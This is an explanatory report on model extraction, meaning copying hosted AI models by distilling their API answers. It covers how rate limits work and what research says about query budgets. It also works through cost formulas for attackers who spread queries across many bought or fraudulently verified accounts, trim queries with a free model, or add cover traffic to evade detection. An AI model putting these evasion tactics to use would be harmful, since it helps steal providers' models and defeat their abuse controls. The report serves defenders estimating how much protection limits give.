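# API rate limits as a defence against model extraction, and how attackers spread queries across accounts

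## Model extraction and how API rate limits work

Model extraction means building a copy of an AI model, or of some of its abilities, from the model's answers to queries, without breaking into the provider's systems. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run their models on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send requests and receive the model's answers. A model that customers can reach only this way is called a hosted model. A request and its answer make up one query, and a customer who saves enough queries has a set of training examples for another model. Providers set rate limits, which cap how many requests, or how much text, each customer may send in a given time. Rate limits exist mainly for other reasons, but they also slow down anyone collecting answers in bulk.

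### From answers to a copy

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments*, break the procedure into two steps. The attacker first chooses N inputs, sends them to the target model M and records the outputs, which yields the data set

D = {(x₁, M(x₁)), …, (x_N, M(x_N))}.

Then the attacker trains a second model f on D, adjusting it until the total error

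ℓ(f(x₁), M(x₁)) + … + ℓ(f(x_N), M(x_N))

is as small as possible. Here ℓ measures how far the copy's output lies from the original's on a single input. A rate limit acts on N, or rather on how quickly N can grow.

M's outputs are labels if it is an image classifier and written answers if it is a large language model. Training one model (the student) on the written answers of another (the teacher) is called distillation. Developers routinely and lawfully distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distillation is also the usual way to extract somebody else's language model. The student has usually had some training already. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a security non-profit's list of risks, describes attackers who generate synthetic training data with the target and use it to fine-tune (train further) another foundation model.

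Model extraction copies a model's behaviour. The weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine every output, stay on the provider's servers. An attacker who steals the weights has the original model with all its abilities, whereas extraction produces a different model that answers much as the original does on the kinds of input the attacker asked about, and perhaps badly on others. Very simple models are an exception. *Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) notes that a few queries and some algebra recover a linear function exactly. With a frontier language model, an attacker can realistically aim only for a useful substitute. Rate limits don't protect against leaks of the model itself, which OWASP's *Input threats*, part of its AI Exchange guide, treats as separate threats.

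Guidance for defenders uses several names for model extraction. Wang and colleagues call it "model stealing", and OWASP calls it "model exfiltration". The closest technique in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and of mitigations, is "Create Proxy AI Model". NIST, the US standards institute, has published a common vocabulary for the whole field in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

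The most obvious motive for copying a model is money. An attacker can stop paying for the service, or compete with its owner, without the expense of gathering data and training from scratch. Wang and colleagues express this as the cost of building a model of a given quality from data collected in the world, divided by the cost of building it from the provider's answers. When this ratio is above 1, copying is cheaper. The ratio doesn't include time, so a rate limit lowers it only to the extent that delay, or the effort of avoiding it, raises the attacker's costs. *Model Extraction*, a short guide from the US research organisation RAND, gives another motive, which is to search the copy for weaknesses before attacking the original. RAND rates the difficulty of extraction as low to moderate, and calls it relatively easy where a provider has no access controls or query limits.

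### What a provider counts

A provider has to identify callers to limit their requests. A customer registers an account, which belongs to an organisation. The organisation holds the contract and pays the bill, and may be a large company or one person. It creates API keys, secret strings that its programs send with each request to identify the caller. One organisation can hold many keys, often one for each program or team.

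Providers then apply several caps at once, and a request has to fit under all of them.

- Requests per minute: the number of calls, whatever their length.
- Tokens per minute: the amount of text. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, on average a little shorter than an English word. Under Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company caps input tokens (what the customer sends) and output tokens (what the model writes) separately. The usual per-minute token cap at Google covers input only.
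- Requests or tokens per day. Google resets its daily request quota at midnight Pacific time.
- Money per month. OpenAI sets an approved monthly usage limit for each organisation, apart from any budget that the customer chooses.
- Concurrency: the number of requests in progress at one moment. Google, for example, allows 100 concurrent batch requests, which are bulk jobs that run in the background. If a provider allowed 100 ordinary requests at a time and each took 20 seconds, a customer could not get past 300 a minute however generous the other caps were.

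A customer is limited by whichever cap they reach first. In OpenAI's example, a customer allowed 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute could use up the requests with 20 very short prompts and still have almost all of the tokens left.

When a request exceeds a limit, the server returns error code 429 instead of an answer, often with a "retry-after" value that gives the number of seconds to wait. Retrying repeatedly does not help, since OpenAI counts failed requests towards the per-minute limit too. OpenAI also sends a 429 to customers who are within their limits but whose traffic has grown too fast. Its rule of thumb is that traffic above a million input tokens a minute should rise by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. When a customer reaches Anthropic's monthly spending cap, the 429 has no retry-after value, because service resumes only on the first of the next month unless the customer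 obtains a higher limit.

### The token bucket

Anthropic enforces its limits with the token bucket algorithm, a standard way to limit the average rate while allowing short bursts. The "tokens" are permits, not tokens of text. The server keeps a count of permits, called the bucket, for each customer. The count rises at a steady refill rate up to a maximum, the bucket size. Each request uses one permit, and a request made when the bucket is empty gets a 429 error.

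Take a bucket that holds 5 permits and refills at 1 per second:

| Time | Permits available | Requests sent | Answered | Refused (429) | Permits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 s | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 s | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The opening burst empties the bucket, and two requests fail. A second later, one permit has come back. By the last row, the customer has sent no requests for 16 seconds, but the bucket was full after four seconds and the permits due after that were lost. A customer therefore can't save up more than a full bucket of permits, however long they wait.

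With bucket size b and refill rate r, at most b + r × t requests get through in any stretch of t seconds. In the example, where b is 5 and r is 1 per second, that is 65 in the busiest possible minute and 86,405 in a day. The burst allowance matters to a person who clicks five times in a row, but it adds only 5 requests to a day of continuous collection, so the refill rate determines almost all of the daily total. Anthropic warns that it may enforce 60 requests a minute as 1 per second, which is equivalent to a bucket that holds one permit.

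A simpler design resets a counter at the start of every minute. Its flaw is that a customer with a limit of 60 can send 60 requests in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next. A bucket that refills continuously avoids this because it doesn't restore the whole limit at once. It can also limit the amount of text, with each request using one permit per token. Anthropic estimates the number of input tokens when a request arrives, corrects the estimate during processing, and counts output tokens as the model produces them.

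### Published limits in late 2026

Anthropic sorts organisations into tiers by usage history and account standing, and moves them up automatically as they use the API. New organisations may start in an Evaluation tier with limits below the standard ones, which the company describes as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. Above that come Start, Build and Scale, then a Custom tier with negotiated limits and no monthly cap. In late November 2026 the published figures, read in the order of the tiers, included these:

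| | Start | Build | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap per month | $500 | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.x, requests per minute | 4,000 | 10,000 | 13,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.x, input tokens per minute | 500,000 | 1,500,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.x, output tokens per minute | 100,000 | 300,000 | 800,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, output tokens per minute | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
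| Batch requests waiting in the queue | 200,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 |

The output and spending caps usually restrict extraction more than the request limit does. The Start tier allows 4,000 requests a minute for Fable, but at 500 tokens an answer, its output cap allows only 200 answers a minute. The spending cap of $500 a month is tighter still. A month at the full output rate would come to 4.3 billion tokens, which $500 would cover only if a million tokens cost less than 12 cents, a small fraction of the price of frontier models.

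Input caps are looser than they appear, because Anthropic by default does not count input read from its cache, which stores text the customer has sent before. With a cap of 2 million input tokens a minute and 80% of input coming from the cache, a customer can process 10 million a minute. The output cap is therefore a more reliable measure of how much training text one customer can collect. Batch jobs need counting too, since all three companies limit them separately from ordinary requests.

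OpenAI has three paid tiers, Build, Launch and Grow. An organisation moves up automatically once it has bought enough credit in total, and it can see the limits for each model in its account settings. Google also shows per-minute limits only in the customer's account, but in July 2026 it published the requirements for each tier. Tier 1 requires a linked billing account, Tier 2 requires $100 in payments and three days since the first successful one, and Tier 3 requires $1,000 and 30 days. The billing caps for the three tiers are $250, $2,000, and between $20,000 and more than $100,000. Some customers also have a spending limit over a rolling ten minutes, $10 in Tier 1 and $200 in the higher tiers. Because of the waiting periods, a new customer cannot reach the top tier on the first day, however much they spend. Rules can differ when access is sold through another company. On AWS, Amazon's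 cloud service, customers of the Claude platform do not advance automatically and have to ask an Anthropic representative for higher limits.

Holding more API keys does not give a customer more capacity at any of the three companies. Anthropic applies its limits by organisation, OpenAI by organisation and project, and Google by project, "not per API key". Ten keys in one Anthropic organisation therefore share the same limit. Anthropic also lets customers set lower limits for workspaces (subdivisions of an organisation). For example, an organisation with a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute might restrict one workspace to 30,000. The organisation's own limit still applies even if its workspace limits add up to more. These rules do not combine the usage of separate organisations that belong to the same party.

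### What the limits are for

OpenAI gives three reasons for its limits: preventing abuse, keeping access fair, and controlling the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is a flood of requests meant to overload the service. Google gives similar reasons and adds that its spending limits guard against unexpected charges. Anthropic cites misuse, capacity, unintentional overspending and fair distribution of resources. Extraction might fall under "misuse" or "abuse", but none of the three companies mentions it when explaining the limits. The size of the limits makes more sense as capacity planning, because a business that serves thousands of its own users through one organisation needs thousands of requests a minute.

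Security guidance recommends rate limits against model copying, but not uniformly. RAND says that missing API rate limits let attackers collect thousands of input-output pairs and train a copycat model. Yet the table of controls in RAND's *Operate* lists the cap on requests per source as a defence against resource exhaustion and denial of service, not model stealing. For model stealing, the table lists other measures, including restricted access, monitoring for misuse and unique tokens for each application.

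MITRE's mitigation AML.M0004 is to "limit the total number and rate of queries a user can perform", as reproduced in CIRCL's *MITRE ATLAS Course of Action*. Prompt Risk DB, a third-party mirror of MITRE's catalogue, lists "Create Proxy AI Model" among the techniques this mitigation covers. A per-user limit does little if the provider does not know who its users are, and MITRE separately recommends that providers verify identities before granting access to a production model. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' security, has drafted a requirement for model rate limiting that cites the "Model theft" entry in OWASP's 2023 list. OWASP's 2025 list covers model replication under unbounded consumption and recommends a quota for each "single source entity". Unbounded consumption ranked tenth in the 2025 edition and sixth in the 2026 edition, going by the order in SC Media's *OWASP updates Top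 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

OWASP gives the fullest advice in its AI Exchange. It lists copying a model through large-scale harvesting among the attacks that rate limits should hinder, but says the limits slow attacks rather than prevent them. It suggests a cap for each actor (a user, an API key or a session) and a second cap on total use across all actors, to counter distributed or collusive attacks. If the first cap is set per key, it is weaker than what the large providers already do. The cap on total use is hard to apply at a company whose ordinary traffic is much larger than any one campaign, because a cap low enough to stop the campaign would also block customers.

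OWASP advises judging a rate limit by estimating how many queries an attack needs and how long the limit would make it take. In its example, an attack of 10,000 queries at one a minute takes about 167 hours, long enough for a working detection system to detect it. The same attack would take 50 minutes at the 200 answers a minute worked out above for Anthropic's Start tier. OWASP also cautions that the effective limit can differ from the configured one when an attacker has several accounts.

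## Estimating how many queries a copy needs

The 10,000 queries in OWASP's example are an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy. An attacker's real query budget, the number of queries needed to make a good enough copy, depends on the model and on what the copy is for. Published figures range from 41 to as many as 400 million queries. Zhao and colleagues want evaluations to report a copy's quality together with the number of queries used to make it. Defenders need both figures too, because a query count means little unless they know what the resulting copy could do.

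*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) distinguishes two standards of success, accuracy and fidelity. An accurate copy does as well as the original on some kind of task, which is all a company needs if it wants a cheap substitute. A faithful copy gives the same output as the original on every input, including inputs the original gets wrong.

### Classifiers and image models

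The lowest counts come from Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, who attacked models that they had trained themselves, some of them on the prediction services of Amazon and BigML. Their simplest target was logistic regression. Such a model takes d numbers describing, say, a loan applicant, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant β and converts the sum into a probability p. The services returned p with high precision, so every answer gave the attacker one linear equation:

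w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β = ln(p / (1 − p)).

There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them. On the researchers' data sets, that meant 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The number of queries did not depend on how much data the owner had used for training.

An attacker needs more equations to copy a bigger model. For a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters, 2,225 queries produced a copy that agreed with it on 98.7% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries produced one that agreed on 99.96%. On the live services, the team needed between 650 and 4,013 queries to make copies that matched the originals on every input tested, and the slowest of these attacks took 35 minutes. When a model returned only its chosen label, without a probability, the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries. For simple models that return precise probabilities, a defender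 can therefore assume that an attacker needs between half a query and five queries per parameter.

Image classifiers have far too many parameters for that approach, but an attacker who only wants an accurate copy doesn't have to solve for them. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) studied an attacker who knows nothing about the original model's training data or internal design. Random photographs worked well enough as queries, even when they looked nothing like the original's training images and the copy had a different architecture. Orekondy and colleagues also made what they considered a reasonable copy of a popular commercial image API for $30.

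*Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) puts the query budget of Knockoff Nets in the thousands. MAZE and DFME, two later attacks that generate their own images instead of using public ones, need millions of queries. Knockoff Nets is still a standard test, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of its two attacks.

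The low count depends on certain conditions, though. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), a follow-up study, the API returns all the probabilities for every image, and the attacker starts from a public pre-trained network. According to *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the attack did well across different architectures as long as both the original and the copy used pre-trained networks. An attacker who starts from a capable public model needs queries only for what that model hasn't learned, which matters even more with language models.

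### One layer of a production language model

Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could recover a small part of a commercial language model almost exactly. For each token it writes, such a model computes an internal list of h numbers and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. h is typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary is much larger (about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4). The scores can therefore vary in only h independent ways, so after an attacker has collected h complete lists of scores, each further list is a combination of the earlier ones. This reveals h, and the lists also determine W up to an unknown linear transformation.

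Obtaining complete lists took the most queries. The APIs of the time showed probabilities for only the top five tokens, and the attack used one of the five as a reference point, so each query revealed four scores. With a vocabulary of 100,000, one list takes 25,000 queries. If h is 2,000, the attacker needs 2,000 lists, or 50 million queries.

The measured figures are of the same order of magnitude. Carlini and colleagues recovered the layer from OpenAI's ada model, where h is 1,024, with fewer than 20 million queries for $4. Babbage, where h is 2,048, took fewer than 40 million queries and cost $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they measured only h, to keep the weights secure, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would take up to 400 million queries and cost $2,000 or $8,000, depending on the version.

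These prices are low because each query contained only a handful of tokens. A cap on requests would therefore slow such an attack a great deal, while a cap on spending would have little effect. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Such changes can greatly increase the number of queries needed. The researchers' most efficient method without access to probabilities needed about 15 times as many queries per score.

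The method recovers only one layer, which is not enough for a working model, and the team saw no obvious way to extend it to the others. For a provider worried about a competitor building a substitute, the number of answers needed to train a student model by distillation matters more.

### Skills the student has and skills it lacks

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, measured how many queries a copy needs for school mathematics and found that the number depends on the student model. Some student models can already solve the problems and need examples only to learn how to set out an answer, which Khilar calls elicitation. Others have to learn how to solve the problems.

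Khilar trained small open models on different-sized sets of prompts and answers, then tested them on 400 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. Before this training, Qwen2.5-0.5B solved about a third of the problems and SmolLM2-360M solved 14. The table gives each model's gain over its starting score in percentage points.

| Examples | Qwen2.5-0.5B (had the skill) | SmolLM2-360M (lacked it) |
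|---|---|---|
| 100 | +9.8 | |
| 300 | +7.5 | |
| 900 | +8.6 | |
| 1,000 | | +7.5 |
| 3,000 | | +10.4 |
| 10,000 | | +15.9 |

The Qwen figures are averages of three training runs with different random seeds. The runs differed by a point or two, so the dip at 300 is probably noise. Qwen stopped improving after the first 100 examples. A larger Qwen model, tested on competition problems, also did no better with more examples, gaining 12.0 points from 1,000 and 11.6 from 4,000.

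The first 1,000 examples raised SmolLM2's score by 7.5 points, the next 2,000 by 2.9, and the next 7,000 by 5.5. The gain per query shrank, but the score was still rising at 10,000, when the model solved only about 19% of the problems. The experiment therefore gives no upper bound on the number of queries needed to teach a model a skill it lacks.

The content of the queries also affects how many a copy needs. When Khilar replaced half of the mathematics with ordinary chat messages, as an attacker might do for cover traffic, SmolLM2 scored 2.8 to 3.8 points lower at every size. A mixed set taught it about as much as a purely mathematical set half as large. In another test, all the prompts were real users' messages, half of them about mathematics, and 3,000 of them raised the model's score by 2.2 points instead of 10.4. Cover traffic roughly doubles the number of queries needed for a student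 that has to learn the skill, but it caused no measurable loss for the small Qwen model.

The evidence is thin because both students are tiny by 2026 standards, and the rising curve comes from one model, one benchmark and two seeds. The answers came from published data sets and recorded ChatGPT conversations, and a student might improve more per query with answers from a live frontier model. Khilar also warns that SmolLM2 may have learned some answer format as well as mathematics, since a set of just 213 rewritten problems raised its score by 3.5 points. The training methods also differed, as Khilar updated all of SmolLM2's parameters but only a small added set in the larger Qwen model. The contrast between the flat curve and the rising one is more reliable than any single figure in the table.

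### Small and large sets of reasoning examples

Research on reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, covers much larger students. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to distil its own R1 model into six students, built on Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

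Muennighoff and colleagues compared several 32-billion-parameter models on three benchmarks, with scores given as percentages. AIME has 30 competition problems, MATH-500 has 500 somewhat easier ones, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions.

| Model | Examples | Teacher | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
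| s1 | 1,000 | Gemini | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | R1 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| R1-distill | 800,000 | R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

s1 achieved about half of DeepSeek's improvement on AIME and more than four fifths on MATH-500, though DeepSeek used 800 times as many examples. The comparison is rough, because the teacher models differ and one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. Sky-T1 scored below s1 on AIME with 17 times as many examples, so the number of examples isn't all that matters. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could match the result from 800,000.

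The s1 model was trained on 1,000 examples, but the team put 59,029 questions to Gemini to get them, so the larger number is its query budget. The team dropped failed requests and badly formatted items, then every question that either of two open Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. From these they chose 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring questions on which Gemini had reasoned at length. Training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain over training on the final 1,000, but training on 1,000 picked at random gave much worse results.

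An attacker could use fewer queries by first removing the questions that a free model can already solve. This filter requires no queries to the target, and running it first would have avoided more than half of the Gemini queries. Selecting by the length of the reasoning, however, requires the target's answers. A result like s1's therefore takes between 1,000 and 59,029 queries, and probably tens of thousands for an attacker who has to find the good questions. Checking the answers may be unnecessary, since only 53.6% of those in the final set were correct.

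DeepSeek owned the teacher and had no query limit to work around, so its 800,000 is an amount that worked, but nobody has shown that so many were necessary. The resulting students were strong, and according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), they outperformed DeepSeek's attempts to train small models directly by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys groups that tried to reproduce the students with their own mathematics and coding sets, pairing each problem with one or more R1 solutions that had passed a check. If some solutions failed the check, the number of queries was larger than the published size of the set.

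### Does a student copy ability or only style?

These results seem to contradict a well-known earlier finding. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on almost 90,000 ChatGPT conversations and answers on many topics. Human raters judged about 70% of the best copy's outputs to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and factual questions, the copies did no better than before this training, and sometimes worse.

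The copies had picked up ChatGPT's style. Before training on ChatGPT's answers, the model gave a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. The copy with the most training data did so in 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The raters, who were mostly not experts, took confident, well-organised answers for correct ones. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a broad copy would need either a better starting model or a data set nearly as large as the one used for pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text.

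In the same study, the team also used ChatGPT to generate 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of a benchmark of factual questions. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's benchmark score from 20% to 27%, compared with ChatGPT's 31%. Training on the broad conversations had instead lowered it to 15%. So even in 2023, a student model could acquire a narrow ability from a few thousand examples.

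Later work got better results mainly by using stronger student models. Gudibande and colleagues had expected imitation to work well when both parties start with equally capable models, and the Qwen model behind s1 could already solve 84% of MATH-500. Copying style cannot explain the rise from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME, where every answer is a number that is either right or wrong. It is less clear whether the 1,000 examples taught the model new mathematics or brought out what it could almost do already, though Khilar's results with small students favour the latter.

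The s1 and R1 student models were trained and tested mostly on mathematics, code and science, so they don't show that a few thousand answers can transfer a frontier model's general knowledge. Providers should expect narrow copies to be cheap to make, and to get cheaper as free models improve.

Gudibande and colleagues also used data that no rate limit could restrict. They collected all of their broad examples from websites and chat servers where people had posted ChatGPT's answers, and sent no queries to OpenAI for them.

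### Which budgets a limit can hold back

A provider can measure how many queries a copy of its own model needs instead of relying on published figures. Following Khilar's design, it would train the strongest open model an attacker could start from on growing samples of its own model's answers, and note the sample size at which the copy becomes good enough to compete. It then needs to raise this estimate to account for answers the attacker would discard and any cover traffic, and lower it for answers already available elsewhere. The estimate goes out of date when a better open model appears.

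The published figures below are grouped by type of target and listed from lowest to highest. Where a source gives only the number of training examples, the attack may have used more queries than that.

| Target | Measure of success | Queries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with probabilities | Same label on all tested inputs | 41 on average | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Classifiers on Amazon and BigML | Same output on all tested inputs | 650 to 4,013 | Tramèr and colleagues |
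| Image classifier, public images | Similar performance on its task | Thousands | *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* |
| Image classifier, generated images | Similar performance on its task | Millions | *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* |
| One layer of OpenAI's ada | Near-exact, up to a linear transformation | Under 20 million | Carlini and colleagues |
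| One layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo | The same | Under 400 million (estimate) | Carlini and colleagues |
| School mathematics, student has the skill | +9.8 points | 100 examples | Khilar |
| School mathematics, student lacks it | +7.5 to +15.9 points | 1,000 to 10,000 examples | Khilar |
| ChatGPT's answers to factual questions | From 20% to 27% (ChatGPT: 31%) | 6,000 examples | Gudibande and colleagues |
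| Competition mathematics | AIME from 26.7% to 50.0% | 59,029, of which 1,000 used | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| Competition mathematics | 72.6% on AIME | 800,000 examples | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| ChatGPT as a whole | Equal across all tasks | Unknown; 90,000 examples fell far short | Gudibande and colleagues |

A limit of 1,000 queries a day per customer would be far stricter than those the large companies publish, and many businesses could not work with it. A single customer could still collect 100 answers in two and a half hours, 1,000 in a day and 10,000 in ten days. No usable rate limit will stop an attacker who wants to copy a simple classifier, draw out a skill that the student model nearly has, or teach a small model one narrow subject.

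At the same rate, the 59,029 queries behind s1 would take two months, DeepSeek's 800,000 more than two years, and those for ada's layer up to 55 years. A limit can matter for attacks this large if it covers all of an attacker's accounts together. Attackers of frontier models appear to want this many queries or more, since the biggest campaign Anthropic has reported involved more than 151 million exchanges.

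## Calculating what a rate limit adds in time and money

With a hundred accounts instead of one, the more than two years needed to collect DeepSeek's 800,000 examples at 1,000 queries a day shrink to eight days. A limit on each account therefore puts a price on speed, and a provider can estimate that price from six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Q | Query budget |
| r | Queries one account may send per day |
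| N | Accounts working at the same time |
| c | Price of one query |
| a | Cost of obtaining one account |
| L | Account lifetime: days of use before the provider closes the account |

### Time, accounts and cost per query

N accounts collect N × r queries a day, so the whole job takes

time = Q / (N r) days.

An attacker who wants to finish within D days solves the same equation for the number of accounts:

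N = Q / (r D).

Halving the per-account rate limit r doubles the time extraction takes with a fixed number of accounts, or doubles the number of accounts needed to meet a fixed deadline. No r above zero makes extraction impossible, because an attacker can always compensate by using more accounts.

If all the accounts survive to the end, the attacker buys N of them once. If the provider closes them sooner, each account yields only r × L queries before the attacker has to replace it. Spreading the cost of an account over those queries gives

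cost per query = c + a / (r L),

and the attack uses up Q / (r L) accounts in total. For accounts that outlast the job, D takes the place of L. An attacker would pay c even if there were no limit, so the second term is all that the limit adds in money.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. An attacker needs Q = 1,000,000 queries, each account is limited to r = 10,000 queries a day, a query costs c = $0.01 and an account costs a = $20. The queries cost $10,000 in total. Using one account adds $20 and takes 100 days, while using twenty adds $400 and takes five days. The attacker therefore pays $380 more to finish 95 days sooner, or $4 for each day saved.

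If the provider cuts the limit to 1,000 queries a day per account, the attacker needs 200 accounts to finish in five days, which adds $4,000. If the provider also closes every account after one day, the attacker has to replace all 200 daily. The attack then takes 1,000 accounts and adds $20,000, twice the price of the queries. The table gives the number of accounts and the extra cost for a five-day attack in each case.

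| Limit per account | Accounts last five days | Accounts last one day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 a day | 20 accounts, $400 | 100 accounts, $2,000 |
| 1,000 a day | 200 accounts, $4,000 | 1,000 accounts, $20,000 |

The effects of lower rate limits and faster account closures multiply because the formula multiplies r by L. In this example, a limit ten times lower raises the extra cost tenfold, to $4,000, and an account lifetime five times shorter raises it fivefold, to $2,000. Doing both raises it fiftyfold.

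An attacker whose accounts stay open can save money by running the attack more slowly with fewer accounts. That saving disappears if each account is closed after a day, because running ten accounts at a time for 100 days then takes 1,000 accounts, the same number as finishing in one day. Closures don't slow the attack, though, as long as the attacker has replacements ready.

### What a query costs

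The price of a query depends on its length. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model, costs $2 and $10. At the bottom of the range, OpenAI has listed GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. For a question of 200 tokens, these prices give the following values of c:

| Model | Answer of 500 tokens | Answer of 5,000 tokens | A million short answers |
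|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.0216 | $0.2016 | $21,600 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.0054 | $0.0504 | $5,400 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.00027 | $0.00252 | $270 |

The one cent in the example is more than Sol's price and less than the prices of the two most expensive models. Long worked solutions, the kind used to train student models to imitate reasoning models, cost almost ten times as much as short answers.

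Batch jobs make queries cheaper and raise r. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a batch price of half the standard rate and a separate queue that holds 3 million tokens in the lowest paid tier and 15 billion in the highest. OpenAI counts only input tokens towards this limit, so at 200 input tokens a question, the queue can hold between 15,000 and 75 million questions, depending on the tier.

### Spending caps in the formula

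At OpenAI, as at Anthropic, a new customer's monthly spending cap restricts queries much more than the per-minute limits do. OpenAI's Build tier, which an organisation enters by buying $5 of credit, allows the Astra models a million tokens a minute, enough for about 1,400 short queries a minute or two million a day. The tier also caps spending at $500 a month, which buys about 23,000 short answers from GPT-6.2 Astra. An account running at full speed would reach that cap in about 16 minutes. In Anthropic's Start tier, which has the same $500 cap, collecting the same number of answers from Fable 5.2 would take about two hours.

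Under a monthly cap of S dollars, an account yields at most S/c queries in a month. For an attacker who uses each account up to its cap and then moves to the next, the extra cost per query is a divided by S/c, or

extra cost per query = c × (a / S).

The accounts thus add a fraction a/S to the attacker's bill, regardless of the price per query or the number of queries, apart from rounding up to whole accounts. With a $20 account (a) and a $500 spending cap (S), the fraction is 4%. A million short answers from Fable 5.2 would take 44 such accounts and add $880 to a bill of $21,600. To double the attacker's bill, the provider would have to make each account cost as much as its spending cap.

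Higher tiers weaken the limit further. At OpenAI, $100 in credit purchases raises the monthly limit to $5,000, and $500 raises it to $200,000. The attacker can spend this credit on queries they already planned to make. Going by the published limits alone, a single account in the top tier could collect the million short answers in a few hours. Google requires a waiting period as well as payment for its higher tiers, but an attacker can let many accounts wait in parallel, so the delay applies only once to the whole campaign.

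A spending cap also allows more queries whenever prices fall. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. $500 bought about 156,000 short answers before the cut and about 780,000 after it. A provider that wants to limit how much training data a customer can collect should cap tokens as well as spending, or lower the spending cap whenever it cuts prices.

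### What an account costs

Researchers have measured parts of a, mostly for social media and email accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* presents an index of prices for SMS verification, the step in which a new user enters a code that the platform has sent to their phone. The study behind the index, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost on average:

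| Country | Price |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. These prices matter to AI companies that also rely on phone verification. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, a customer must verify a phone number to create a first API key, but not to open an account or create further keys. OpenAI lets one number verify up to three accounts, which could cut the verification cost per account to a third.

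If the buyer pays for failed attempts, a working account costs a/s, where a is the price of an attempt and s is the share of attempts that succeed. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one big supplier and more than 90% with another. At the US average of $0.26 per attempt, a working account would cost $1.24 with the first supplier and $0.29 or less with the second. This assumes that both charge the average price, but the second may well charge more.

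In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues studied the market by buying 121,027 fraudulent Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was 4 cents. Sellers filled 70% of the orders within a day and 90% within three days, and they stockpiled accounts months ahead, partly because buyers valued older ones. Attackers who can order accounts that quickly, or keep spares, lose little time when a provider closes some of their accounts.

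Thomas and colleagues then built a classifier to recognise the sellers' accounts, and Twitter disabled 95% of those the classifier found. List prices hardly moved afterwards, but 90% of the accounts the researchers bought immediately after the closure were already suspended when they arrived. With one account in ten working, a usable account cost about 40 cents, ten times the list price, unless the seller replaced the suspended ones, as some promised to do within 48 hours. A provider that looked only at list prices would have thought the closure had failed.

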